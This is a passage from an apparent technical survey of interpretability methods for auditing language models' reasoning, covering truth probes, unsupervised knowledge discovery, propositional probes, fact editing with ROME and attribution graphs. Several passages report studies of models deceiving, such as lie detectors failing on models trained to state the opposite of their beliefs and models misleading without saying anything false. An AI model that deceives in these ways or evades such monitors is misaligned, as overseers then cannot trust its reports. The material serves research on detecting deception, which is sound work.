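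They generated the examples in two ways. In "rules first", they picked facts and rules at random and worked out which statements followed. In "answers first", they decided at random which statements would be true and then picked facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce any problem. Each training set came from 560,000 examples. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps |
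|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |

The laws of logic are the same in both sets, so a network that had learned them should do equally well on both. But the network trained on "answers first" failed a third of the one-step problems in the other set. This doesn't fit the explanation suggested by the second row alone, that BERT had learned to apply rules a few times in succession and guessed after that. Training on both sets together didn't help much, since accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% on a slightly altered version of "answers first".

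One shortcut was to count the rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "true". This was the answer to 92.7% of the "rules first" problems with 80 rules. Zhang and colleagues removed this correlation for problems with up to 80 rules and retrained BERT. Its accuracy on six-step "answers first" problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, which indicates that it had been relying on the count and still used other shortcuts.

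Removing every shortcut from the data is impractical. Of the problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and a certain average rule length, 99.1% have the answer "true". To balance the answers, the experimenter can keep only the 0.9% that are false and an equal number of true ones, or 1.8% of the total. This requires generating about 56 problems for each one kept, and that number rises steeply with each further property to be balanced.

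Zhang and colleagues didn't examine BERT's activations, so they can't tell what it computed instead. But their result shows that rules extracted only from examples of a network's answers can misdescribe how it reached them. The correct laws of logic would have matched BERT's answers on nearly all of the test problems that resembled its training data, even though BERT wasn't using those laws.

### From small networks to language models

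Small networks are not always easier to read. *A Implies B* (2024) compared three-layer transformers, which were trained on logic problems, to pretrained language models, which were given a few worked examples. A typical problem has the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", gives the truth values of A, B and D, and asks about C. The small networks were almost always right, but they mixed processing the facts with writing the proof. The pretrained models, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, scored between 70% and 86% but divided the work more clearly.

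To find the parts involved, the study changed the question from C to E, recorded each attention head's output, and inserted it into the computation for C. The heads that pushed the answer towards the one for E fell into four groups, which find the relevant rule, move information about it to the place where the answer begins, find the relevant facts, and choose the answer. These heads act mostly after the model reads the question. An auditor who examined the activations before that point might find the rule and the facts but no conclusion drawn from them.

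A failure similar to the one on reserved facts occurs with ordinary language. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on text about people, some of whom never appeared in any passage that combined facts. The models answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but failed to combine those facts. Nine ways of adding combined facts to the training text helped with new questions about the people in the added passages, but never with questions about anyone else.

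For a commercial model, an auditor rarely knows which facts appeared together in the training text. A correct answer to a two-step question might therefore be a new inference or a memory, and the auditor has to intervene on the pretrained model to tell which. The intermediate conclusion is also harder to find, because a real name or place can take up several tokens and have many meanings. In the small experiments, Wang's entities were single tokens by default, and Brinkmann's network had separate tokens for a node as parent and as child.

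The limit on depth does seem to apply to language models too. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of their multi-step reasoning, describes the number of layers as the main bottleneck for reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and reports that some tasks need a minimum number of layers. A model can get around this limit by writing out its steps and reading them back. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that even a one-layer transformer can trace a path through a tree if it outputs the path one node at a time.

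## Reading and editing single facts in language models

An auditor needs a way to read a single line of a reason log, such as "The bridge is closed", from the model before they can check how one line depends on another. Auditors usually can't retrain a commercial language model on facts they choose, but with access to its internals, they can record its activations and edit both the activations and the weights.

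### A linear probe and its control

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that an investigator trains on another network's activations. Suppose the auditor collects statements known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and records the activations at one layer at the last token of each. If h is the list of activations for one statement and μ is the average over all the training statements, a linear probe calculates the probability that the statement is true as

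p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts only w, which has one weight per activation, and leaves the language model unchanged. For example, with two activations, if w is (2, −1) and h − μ is (1.5, 1), the weighted sum is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2, which σ turns into a probability of 0.88. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses this formula and calls w a truth direction.

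A probe can fit its training statements perfectly without revealing anything about the language model. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model that Poulis and colleagues studied, has 4,096 activations per token in its residual stream, and their simplest training set had 1,116 statements. A linear probe with more weights than training statements can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. Testing the probe on new statements helps, but may not be enough if the same cities appear in the training and test sets.

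As a control, the auditor can toss a coin once for each city and train a second probe to predict the result from statements about that city. The language model contains no information about the tosses, so the second probe can succeed on new statements only by memorizing each city's result and recognizing the city. If the truth probe scores 90% and the coin probe 85%, memorization could explain most of the truth probe's success. If the coin probe scores only 52%, memorization probably doesn't explain most of that success.

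A probe can also look better than it is when one label is much more common than the other. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses probes for 100 objects, in texts about seven boxes that hold up to three objects each. A probe that always answers "not in this box" is right for at least 97 of the 100. Counting only the objects that the text mentions is stricter, but if every box is full, that probe is still right for 18 of 21 objects, or 86%. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) consider it an unsolved problem how to design sound probing experiments. They could draw strong conclusions from their own probes because they used a synthetic grid world whose causal structure they knew exactly.

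### Looking for truth without labels

Auditors most want to read a model's beliefs about questions that nobody can answer, but those questions have no labels to train on. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth direction using only the logical relation between a claim and its negation.

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, writes out both answers to each yes-or-no question. For the bridge, the pair might be "Is the bridge closed? Yes" and "Is the bridge closed? No". The model reads both versions. The researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimizes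 the sum of two losses:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The consistency loss is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets this condition, but its confidence loss is 0.25. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. The probe's final probability for "yes" is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.85.

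The losses do not determine which end of the scale means "true". When scoring each probe, Burns and colleagues used whichever end gave the higher accuracy, and they outlined a way to identify the correct end without labels. Over ten datasets and five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias toward one answer, averaged 67.2%, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%.

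In a further test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, intended to induce more wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that activations can contain a right answer when the output is wrong.

However, properties other than truth can satisfy both losses. A probe that tracked what people would say, like the human simulator in the vault, could score perfectly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most noticeable difference between the two versions, but the next most noticeable one is not necessarily knowledge.

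### What a truth direction tracks

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested the Burns method and Azaria and Mitchell's method, which uses labels. Both failed to generalize in basic ways, and the probes trained with labels did badly on negated statements. In the same year, Marks and Tegmark reported more encouraging results. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary, their truth directions came from activations that influenced the model's output, and the directions carried over to new topics and sentence structures.

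Comparing layers makes the two results easier to reconcile. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on plain statements about cities and tested it on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so the probe scored the false statement higher than the true one in nearly every pair.

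A probe on an early layer can work on plain statements but fail on negated ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way. It would correctly label "Paris is in France" as true, but it would label "Paris is not in Australia" as false because Paris and Australia don't belong together. In the middle layers, a direction that tracks truth with or without "not" becomes dominant, and the same training produces a probe that works on both kinds of statement. An auditor who tested an early layer only on plain statements would have seen near-perfect accuracy and missed the failure on negated ones.

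*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that how well a probe works on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, the study found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical variants of a statement but less well to question-answering benchmarks.

Poulis and colleagues suspected that the number of steps needed to judge a statement was part of the reason. To test this, they kept the subject the same but used statements that take more steps to judge, such as that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on two-city lists, which the model can judge by comparing two facts, scored 0.57 on the five-city lists. A probe trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained some information about the answer, but in a different direction. Probes trained on arithmetic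 problems with one operation also did much worse on problems with two, and those trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

These results are discouraging for a reason log because a truth direction is most reliable for recalled facts, such as line 1 of the haulage record, and least reliable where the model has to work something out, as in lines 3 and 5. Poulis and colleagues examined only the last token and tested models with at most 9 billion parameters, so larger models may do better or store such conclusions elsewhere.

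The wording around a statement also matters. When the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct, the truth directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Poulis and colleagues also describe other research which found that adding a premise before a statement can change a probe's verdict. This could be desirable, since a reading of 4.3 metres should change the verdict on "the bridge is closed", but asking whether a statement is correct gives no evidence about it.

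*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, as well as on lies. Probes trained on one kind often failed on another, but a probe trained on all of them together did well. The study concludes that a model has both general and specialized truth directions. Changing activations along the specialized ones affected behaviour more, so an auditor who uses one general probe for every subject may be reading a direction that has less effect on what the model does. A probe with only two classes, "true" and "false", must assign one of them even to a statement about something the model has no information on. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to this forced choice and use a probe with more than two classes.

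In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models that had been prompted to lie, and found that detection improved as models became more capable. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, whose beliefs Cooney checked in their written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Asking a model whether its own statements are truthful is a strong baseline. When the AI company Anthropic did this in 2025, the average AUROC was 0.82, and its best method raised this only to 0.88.

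Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, showed that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. The haulage model could truthfully tell a customer that the truck left on time while expecting it to arrive late.

### Reading who lives where

A truth probe needs someone to supply the statement. A method that writes the statement itself has to find the concepts in the activations and work out how they are related. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) partly did this for stories about beakers. It turned each possible state of a beaker into a sentence, encoded the sentence with a language model, and trained a probe to pick the state whose encoding best matched the activations at the words introducing that beaker. Someone still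 had to list every possible state of each beaker.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, build propositions from smaller parts. Suppose the model reads "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." The method goes through four steps:

1. A name probe checks the activations at each token and finds "Alice" and "Bob". It has one direction for each name on a fixed list, picks the name with the highest score, and reports nothing if no score passes a threshold.
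2. A country probe finds "Laos" and "Peru" in the same way.
3. For each country, the method compares its activations with those of each name and picks the name with the stronger binding.
4. It outputs LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

The third step solves the problem of the duck and the capybara, where the same concepts can form different propositions. Feng and Steinhardt had earlier found that the activations for a name are roughly the sum of two vectors, one for the name itself and one that works as a tag. The activations for a country have a matching tag. In a simplified version, Alice's tag might be (1, 0), Bob's (0, 1) and Laos's (0.9, 0.1). Multiplying the corresponding numbers in two tags and adding the products gives 0.9 for Alice and Laos and 0.1 for Bob and Laos, so Laos goes with Alice.

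To find where the tags are, Feng and colleagues moved the tags on both names to their midpoint, and did the same for the countries. The model then gave the right country a probability of about 0.5, no better than guessing. They shifted a name's activations in one direction and a country's in another, and looked for pairs of directions that restored the right answer. Fifty of the model's 5,120 dimensions were enough to restore it. Swapping two people's activations in those dimensions made the model swap their countries in its answers, which is evidence that the model uses the tags.

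The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. They tested the probes on new template texts, short stories with the same content and Spanish translations, and compared the results with the model's answers when asked. The table gives the share of texts with all six propositions right and, after the slash, the average overlap. Overlap is the number of propositions in both the produced and correct lists, divided by the number in either. A list with one wrong country has an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71.

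| Text | Probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% / 0.99 | 100% / 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% / 0.90 | 93% / 0.98 |
| Spanish | 26% / 0.78 | 40% / 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 98% / 0.99 | 7% / 0.49 |
| Spanish, trained to answer wrongly | 9% / 0.68 | 0% / 0.00 |

In the last two rows, the activations often contained the right propositions while the model gave wrong answers. The first result is not very surprising, because a model told to give the opposite of the right answer can use the right answer to do so. The second is closer to the problem an auditor would face, because Feng and colleagues had retrained the model to give wrong answers in Spanish, and the Spanish prompts didn't tell it to. In a third test, they described people whose jobs didn't fit gender stereotypes. The probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, so stereotypes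 apparently affect how the model binds the facts together as well as how it answers.

The method can only produce propositions that fit its lists, which contain between 14 and 60 values each. It also infers the relation from the kind of value, so it outputs LivesIn whenever it pairs a name with a country. It would presumably output LivesIn(Alice, Laos) even when given "Alice has never lived in Laos". With three people, the binding scores did not clearly separate the second from the third. Every proposition in these tests was stated in the text, like line 2 of the haulage record, and none was a new conclusion like line 3.

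Facts are also harder to read out when a text describes things that change. In tests with boxes whose contents change, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found no consistent record of what was in all the boxes at the final token, even in a model with 70 billion parameters. An auditor who looked there might not find a complete picture of the situation. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) warns that earlier probes had found the state of the world in models whose predictions suggested that they did not capture that state or did not use it.

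### Finding and changing a stored fact

So far the propositions have been in activations. Stored beliefs, such as the rule in line 1, are in the weights, and Chalmers counts research on locating them as an existing form of propositional interpretability. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced a technique called causal tracing, together with an editing method called ROME. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe both. To trace the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, an investigator would do the following:

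1. Give the model "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that encode "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and a few neighbouring layers, put back the activations from the first run.
4. Measure how far the probability recovers.

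If the probability recovers to 0.5, the restored activations account for (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 54%, of the loss. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of where the information is. The largest average effects were in early-to-middle MLP layers, so Meng and colleagues made their edits there.

ROME changes a single matrix, W, in one MLP layer. It adds vkᵀ, a matrix built from two vectors, k and v, so the output for an input x changes by (k · x)v. If k resembles the model's pattern for the Space Needle, the edit has a large effect on that subject and little effect on subjects with very different patterns. The investigator chooses v so that the model now names another city as the Space Needle's location.

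Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows which layer to edit. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that people usually edit, some in layers 16 to 20. For edits at layer 6, the correlation between how strongly tracing pointed to that layer and how well the edit worked was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 scored 99% on average for producing the new answer, wherever the fact appeared to be stored.

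Peter Hase told Filan that the residual stream probably explains this, because an edit could insert a new answer into the stream before or after the point where the old one enters. He called this explanation speculative, since it is odd that adding information at layer 5 should have the same effect as adding it at layer 15 when the layers between them do different work. Filan suggested that a fact may have no single location, and Hase agreed that the simple picture was probably wrong.

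Hase and colleagues also made the editing task more like tracing by having the edit restore the right answer when the prompt was noisy. The tracing results were then somewhat related to editing success, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. So an auditor who traces the bridge rule to layer 17 can't confirm that location by showing that an edit there changes the answer, because an edit at layer 6 might change it just as well.

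### Whether the consequences change too

Researchers usually judge an edit by three scores. Suppose an edit is meant to make a model say that the Space Needle is in Lisbon instead of Seattle. The first score measures whether the model completes the sentence used for the edit with "Lisbon", and the second measures whether it still does so when the sentence is reworded. The third measures whether the model's answers about similar subjects are unchanged, such as whether it still places other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. An edit could do well on all three even if the model still placed the Space Needle in the United States.

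A stricter test is to question the model about facts that follow from the edited one, such as the country, the local currency or the language on nearby street signs. This matters for a reason log because a belief, as defined here, is a state that later computation uses as true. Suppose the auditor edits the haulage model's rule so that the bridge closes at 5 metres. The model then answers "5 metres" however the question is worded. But when the river is at 4.3 metres, its answer is still that the bridge is closed and the truck will be late. The edit has changed the model's answers about the rule but not whatever it uses to work out whether the bridge is closed.

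Such a result has other possible explanations, and the auditor has to separate them. The model may have stored the consequence as a separate fact. Its training data probably included many statements that the Space Needle is in the United States, and it may never have inferred this from the city. Questions about new situations, such as this morning's reading, are a better test because the model can't have memorized the answers. The fact may also be stored in two copies, as in Wang's small transformers, and the edit may have changed only one. Or the model may be poor at drawing that consequence even without the edit. Hase told Filan that models' answers sometimes contradict what should follow from their other answers, so the auditor should first check that the unedited model gets the consequence right from the old premise.

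It can also be unclear which consequences should change. Someone who learns that the Space Needle is in Lisbon might conclude that engineers moved it, that Lisbon has a copy, or that there is a Lisbon in Washington State. Hase expects it to be harder than people have assumed to edit individual beliefs and to measure whether a model has revised its other beliefs properly.

If the right consequences change in new situations, without any prompt that mentions the edited fact, this is good evidence that the edit reached a belief the model uses in reasoning. Such evidence would support a link in the log as well as a line.

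### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, offer a different way to connect a network's parts with propositions. Their method gives each neuron a number for how strongly it counts for or against a proposition. The investigator chooses a set of cases, labels each one, and treats a proposition as the set of cases in which it is true. The neuron's activations over all the cases then act like evidence, multiplying the probability of each case by e raised to the activation, after which the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The strength is

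½ × log(odds of the proposition afterwards / odds before).

Suppose the bridge is closed in two of four equally likely cases. A neuron has an activation of 2 when the bridge is closed and 0 when it is open. The odds that the bridge is closed rise from 1 to e², or about 7.4, so the neuron's strength for that proposition is ½ × 2 = 1. A negative strength would mean the neuron counts against the proposition. One neuron can have a strength for many propositions, and the method treats a group of neurons by adding their activations.

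Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. In one layer, they took the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against a given digit and reversed their activations while the network processed an image of that digit. For every digit except 1, this changed the network's answer every time. Making the network answer with a chosen digit that wasn't in the image was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. They also applied the method to language models, using propositions such as "the prompt expresses a positive sentiment".

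The strengths depend on the chosen cases. If the river is above 4 metres in exactly the cases where the bridge is closed, the two propositions are the same set of cases, and every neuron has the same strength for both. A reason in this sense links a neuron to a proposition, whereas the "rests on" column of a log links one proposition to another.

### What the investigator has to supply

All of these methods need some of the answer in advance, though they differ in how much.

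| Method | What the investigator needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| Truth probe with labels | Statements known to be true or false, similar to those of interest |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | Yes-or-no questions, but not their answers |
| Propositional probes | Lists of names and values, the relations between them, and example texts with known content |
| Causal tracing | The sentence, its subject and the model's correct answer |
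| ROME | The sentence, its subject, the new answer and a layer to edit |
| Neurons as reasons | A set of labelled cases and the propositions to test |

In the bridge example, an auditor could supply most of this. They know the rule, can write sentences about open and closed bridges, and can make up river gauge readings. But if the driver's surname also made the model expect a delay, these methods would reveal that only if the auditor had already thought to include surnames in the statements, lists or cases.

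## Tracing a language model's conclusion back to its premises

An auditor who hasn't thought of the driver's surname needs a method that finds the concepts behind an answer without a list of candidates. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied such a method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In their introductory example, the model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

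### From activations to an attribution graph

To find concepts that are spread over many neurons, researchers look for sparse features, which are directions in activation space chosen so that only a few are active at once. They approximate an activation x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where each d is a direction, each f is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction from few features. It does not reward features that people can understand, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Someone has to label each feature afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most.

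Lindsey and colleagues trained 30 million such features to do the work of Claude 3.5 Haiku's MLP layers. Putting the features in place of those layers gives a replacement model, which imitates the original but has parts that people can often label. To study one prompt, they do the following:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.
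2. Run the replacement model with the same attention patterns, and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little.
5. Label the remaining features and group those with related meanings.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others. Holding the attention patterns fixed makes direct contributions easy to calculate. For example, if a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 5 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.6, it adds 3 to that feature's input.

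In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals more likely. Together, "Texas" and "say a capital" activate "say Austin".

### Replacing Texas with California

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave words that weren't capitals.

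For the main test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features that represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence that the original model had an internal state for Texas and that later layers used it to choose the capital. If the model had only memorized that "Austin" follows sentences about Dallas, inserting California should not have produced California's capital. Šekrst and Geld note that the check is partly independent of the replacement model, because a replacement that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that failed to appear.

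The replacement model still determined which directions to change and how to divide the activations into features, and a replacement that matches the original's outputs may compute them differently. The effects on other features are also weaker evidence than the change of answer. The interventions hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so changes in features before that layer automatically agree with the graph's direct connections. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the model's output.

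Another possible explanation for the swap's result is that the "California" features already contain some of the answer "Sacramento". Inserting them would then change the output without any later step from state to capital. A 2026 experiment on newer models, described below, tested this possibility for similar questions.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they drew their published examples from those successes. So the Dallas result shows that a commercial model can make a two-step inference without writing it down, but it doesn't show how often models do this.

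### How often models combine two facts

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for two-step inference in three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete it in two steps, the model first has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder.

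To test whether it did, they compared this prompt with one about another song, such as "Thriller", using the logit lens to see which gave a higher score to the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. At the best layer, the right prompt scored higher in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% by chance. They then tested whether the model used this information by changing the activation slightly in the direction that raised the score. In 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

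The smallest model passed both tests on at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. If the two tests were independent, the rate would be about 45% (0.71 × 0.64), so passing one test apparently made a prompt hardly more likely to pass the other. Results varied widely between types of prompt, though. For 12 of the 52 types, the largest model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts. In one of these types, the model had to name the national anthem of the country led by a given president.

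In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied why a model can know two facts but fail to combine them. They started with 82,020 queries and removed those that a model could answer without part of the question. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is". They then compared queries that the models answered correctly with queries that the models got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

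Researchers tested whether a model had identified John Lennon by taking its activation at the word "Imagine", inserting it into a separate prompt that asks for a description, and checking whether the resulting text named him. Across six models, this method found the intermediate entity in 41–78% of cases. For LLaMA 2 13B, it found the entity in 49% of cases where the model answered correctly and 48% where it answered wrongly, so finding John Lennon in the activations was almost no help in predicting whether the model would reach Yoko Ono.

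The intermediate entity usually appeared in early layers and the final answer in later ones. Biran and colleagues suspected that the model sometimes identifies John Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact about his spouse. They tested this by taking an activation from a later layer, inserting it into an earlier layer of the same prompt, and letting the computation continue. Depending on the model and the token, this corrected 32–66% of the wrong answers. The count is generous because an answer counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. Still, the result fits their explanation and resembles what Wang and colleagues found in small transformers, whose upper layers lacked a second copy of some facts.

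A model that correctly answers a question about a famous person may have memorized the combined fact. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) by training Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on made-up facts. The models could combine two of these facts when they wrote out the steps, but failed when they had to answer directly. They could answer directly when one fact was made up and they already knew the other.

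### What later models can do

More recent models do better on facts they learned in ordinary training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", which they had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. But Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three and may score higher.

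These scores measure answers, not internal steps, so memorized associations could account for some of them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues reduce this problem in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by excluding questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training. This filter would probably exclude the Dallas question, because many documents mention both Dallas and Austin.

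Large language models can fail at two-step inference even when the prompt contains all the necessary facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Each prompt listed three people's birth years and paired each person with someone else born in the same year. The models then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. The transformers were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three years, but they lost most of this advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Other architectures did no better than guessing.

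The failure that Balesni reported resembles the one that Karmim and colleagues reported in 2026 for people who never appeared in passages that combined facts. So how a model encountered the facts seems to matter, as well as how capable it is.

Suppose the haulage firm trains its model on one document that says when the bridge closes and another that says which bridge each truck uses. The model may answer questions about either document correctly but fail to connect them unless it writes out the steps. An auditor who added the conclusion because it follows from the premises would then record an inference that the model never made.

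### How a trace can mislead

The Dallas graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so the model apparently has both a two-step route and a memorized association that lead to the same answer. Suppose the two-step route adds 4 to the score for "Austin", the direct association adds 3, and no other word scores above 2. Either route would then be enough, just as Clouseau needed only one of his two facts about the butler. The swap shows that changing the represented state can change the answer, but it doesn't show how much the "Texas" features contributed to the original answer. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes like these in almost every prompt they investigated.

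When a model has several routes to an answer, suppressing one can have a misleadingly small effect. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters, supplies the recipient's name in sentences where one person gives something to another. Some features responded strongly to particular names, and suppressing one lowered the model's preference for that name. But the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly after he suppressed fifteen of these features together. A log that listed any one of them as the reason for the answer would overstate its importance.

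A trace can also include an intermediate fact that had no effect on the output. Biran's wrong answers are one example. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes research from 2025 that also found that higher layers often fail to use an intermediate entity the model has correctly retrieved. Attribution graphs are less prone to this error than probes because they leave out features that contribute little to the output. However, they measure contributions in the replacement model, so an intervention on the original model is still necessary.

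Each graph covers only one prompt, since the attention patterns and error terms are specific to that prompt. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what information came from the word "Dallas" but not why the model attended to that word. A feature's role can change from one prompt to another. One of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas, which hardly matters for finding the capital but might matter a lot in a legal question. In Munigety's experiment, rewording the prompts weakened the features' effects considerably, even where the features activated as before.

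When the method works, a trained researcher usually understands a graph within one or two hours, and testing it can take longer. Analyzing a conversation is a much bigger task than analyzing a single answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal research notes, reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation.

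### States that a model could put into words

Intermediate conclusions might be easier to find if models kept them in a common format. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present evidence that Anthropic's Claude models do this. They call a state verbalizable if the model could put it into words if the occasion arose, even if it never does.

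To find such states, they measured how a small change in an activation would affect what the model writes. If h(ℓ,t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final,t′) is the stream after the last layer at the same or a later token t′, they calculated

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final,t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t)

over many pairs of tokens in a thousand texts. J(ℓ) is a matrix that predicts, on average, how a change at layer ℓ will affect the end of the computation. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens. The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) changes nothing, and it works less well in earlier layers.

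The averaging separates what a state represents from how the model is using it in a particular text. In a question about a spider's legs, a "spider" state makes the answer "8" more likely. But across all kinds of text, it mainly makes the model more likely to write "spider", so the lens shows "spider".

Each token has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues describe the verbalizable part of an activation as a combination of a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. This part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. They compare this part to the global workspace in neuroscience's global workspace theory, which holds a small amount of information that is available to many brain processes. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

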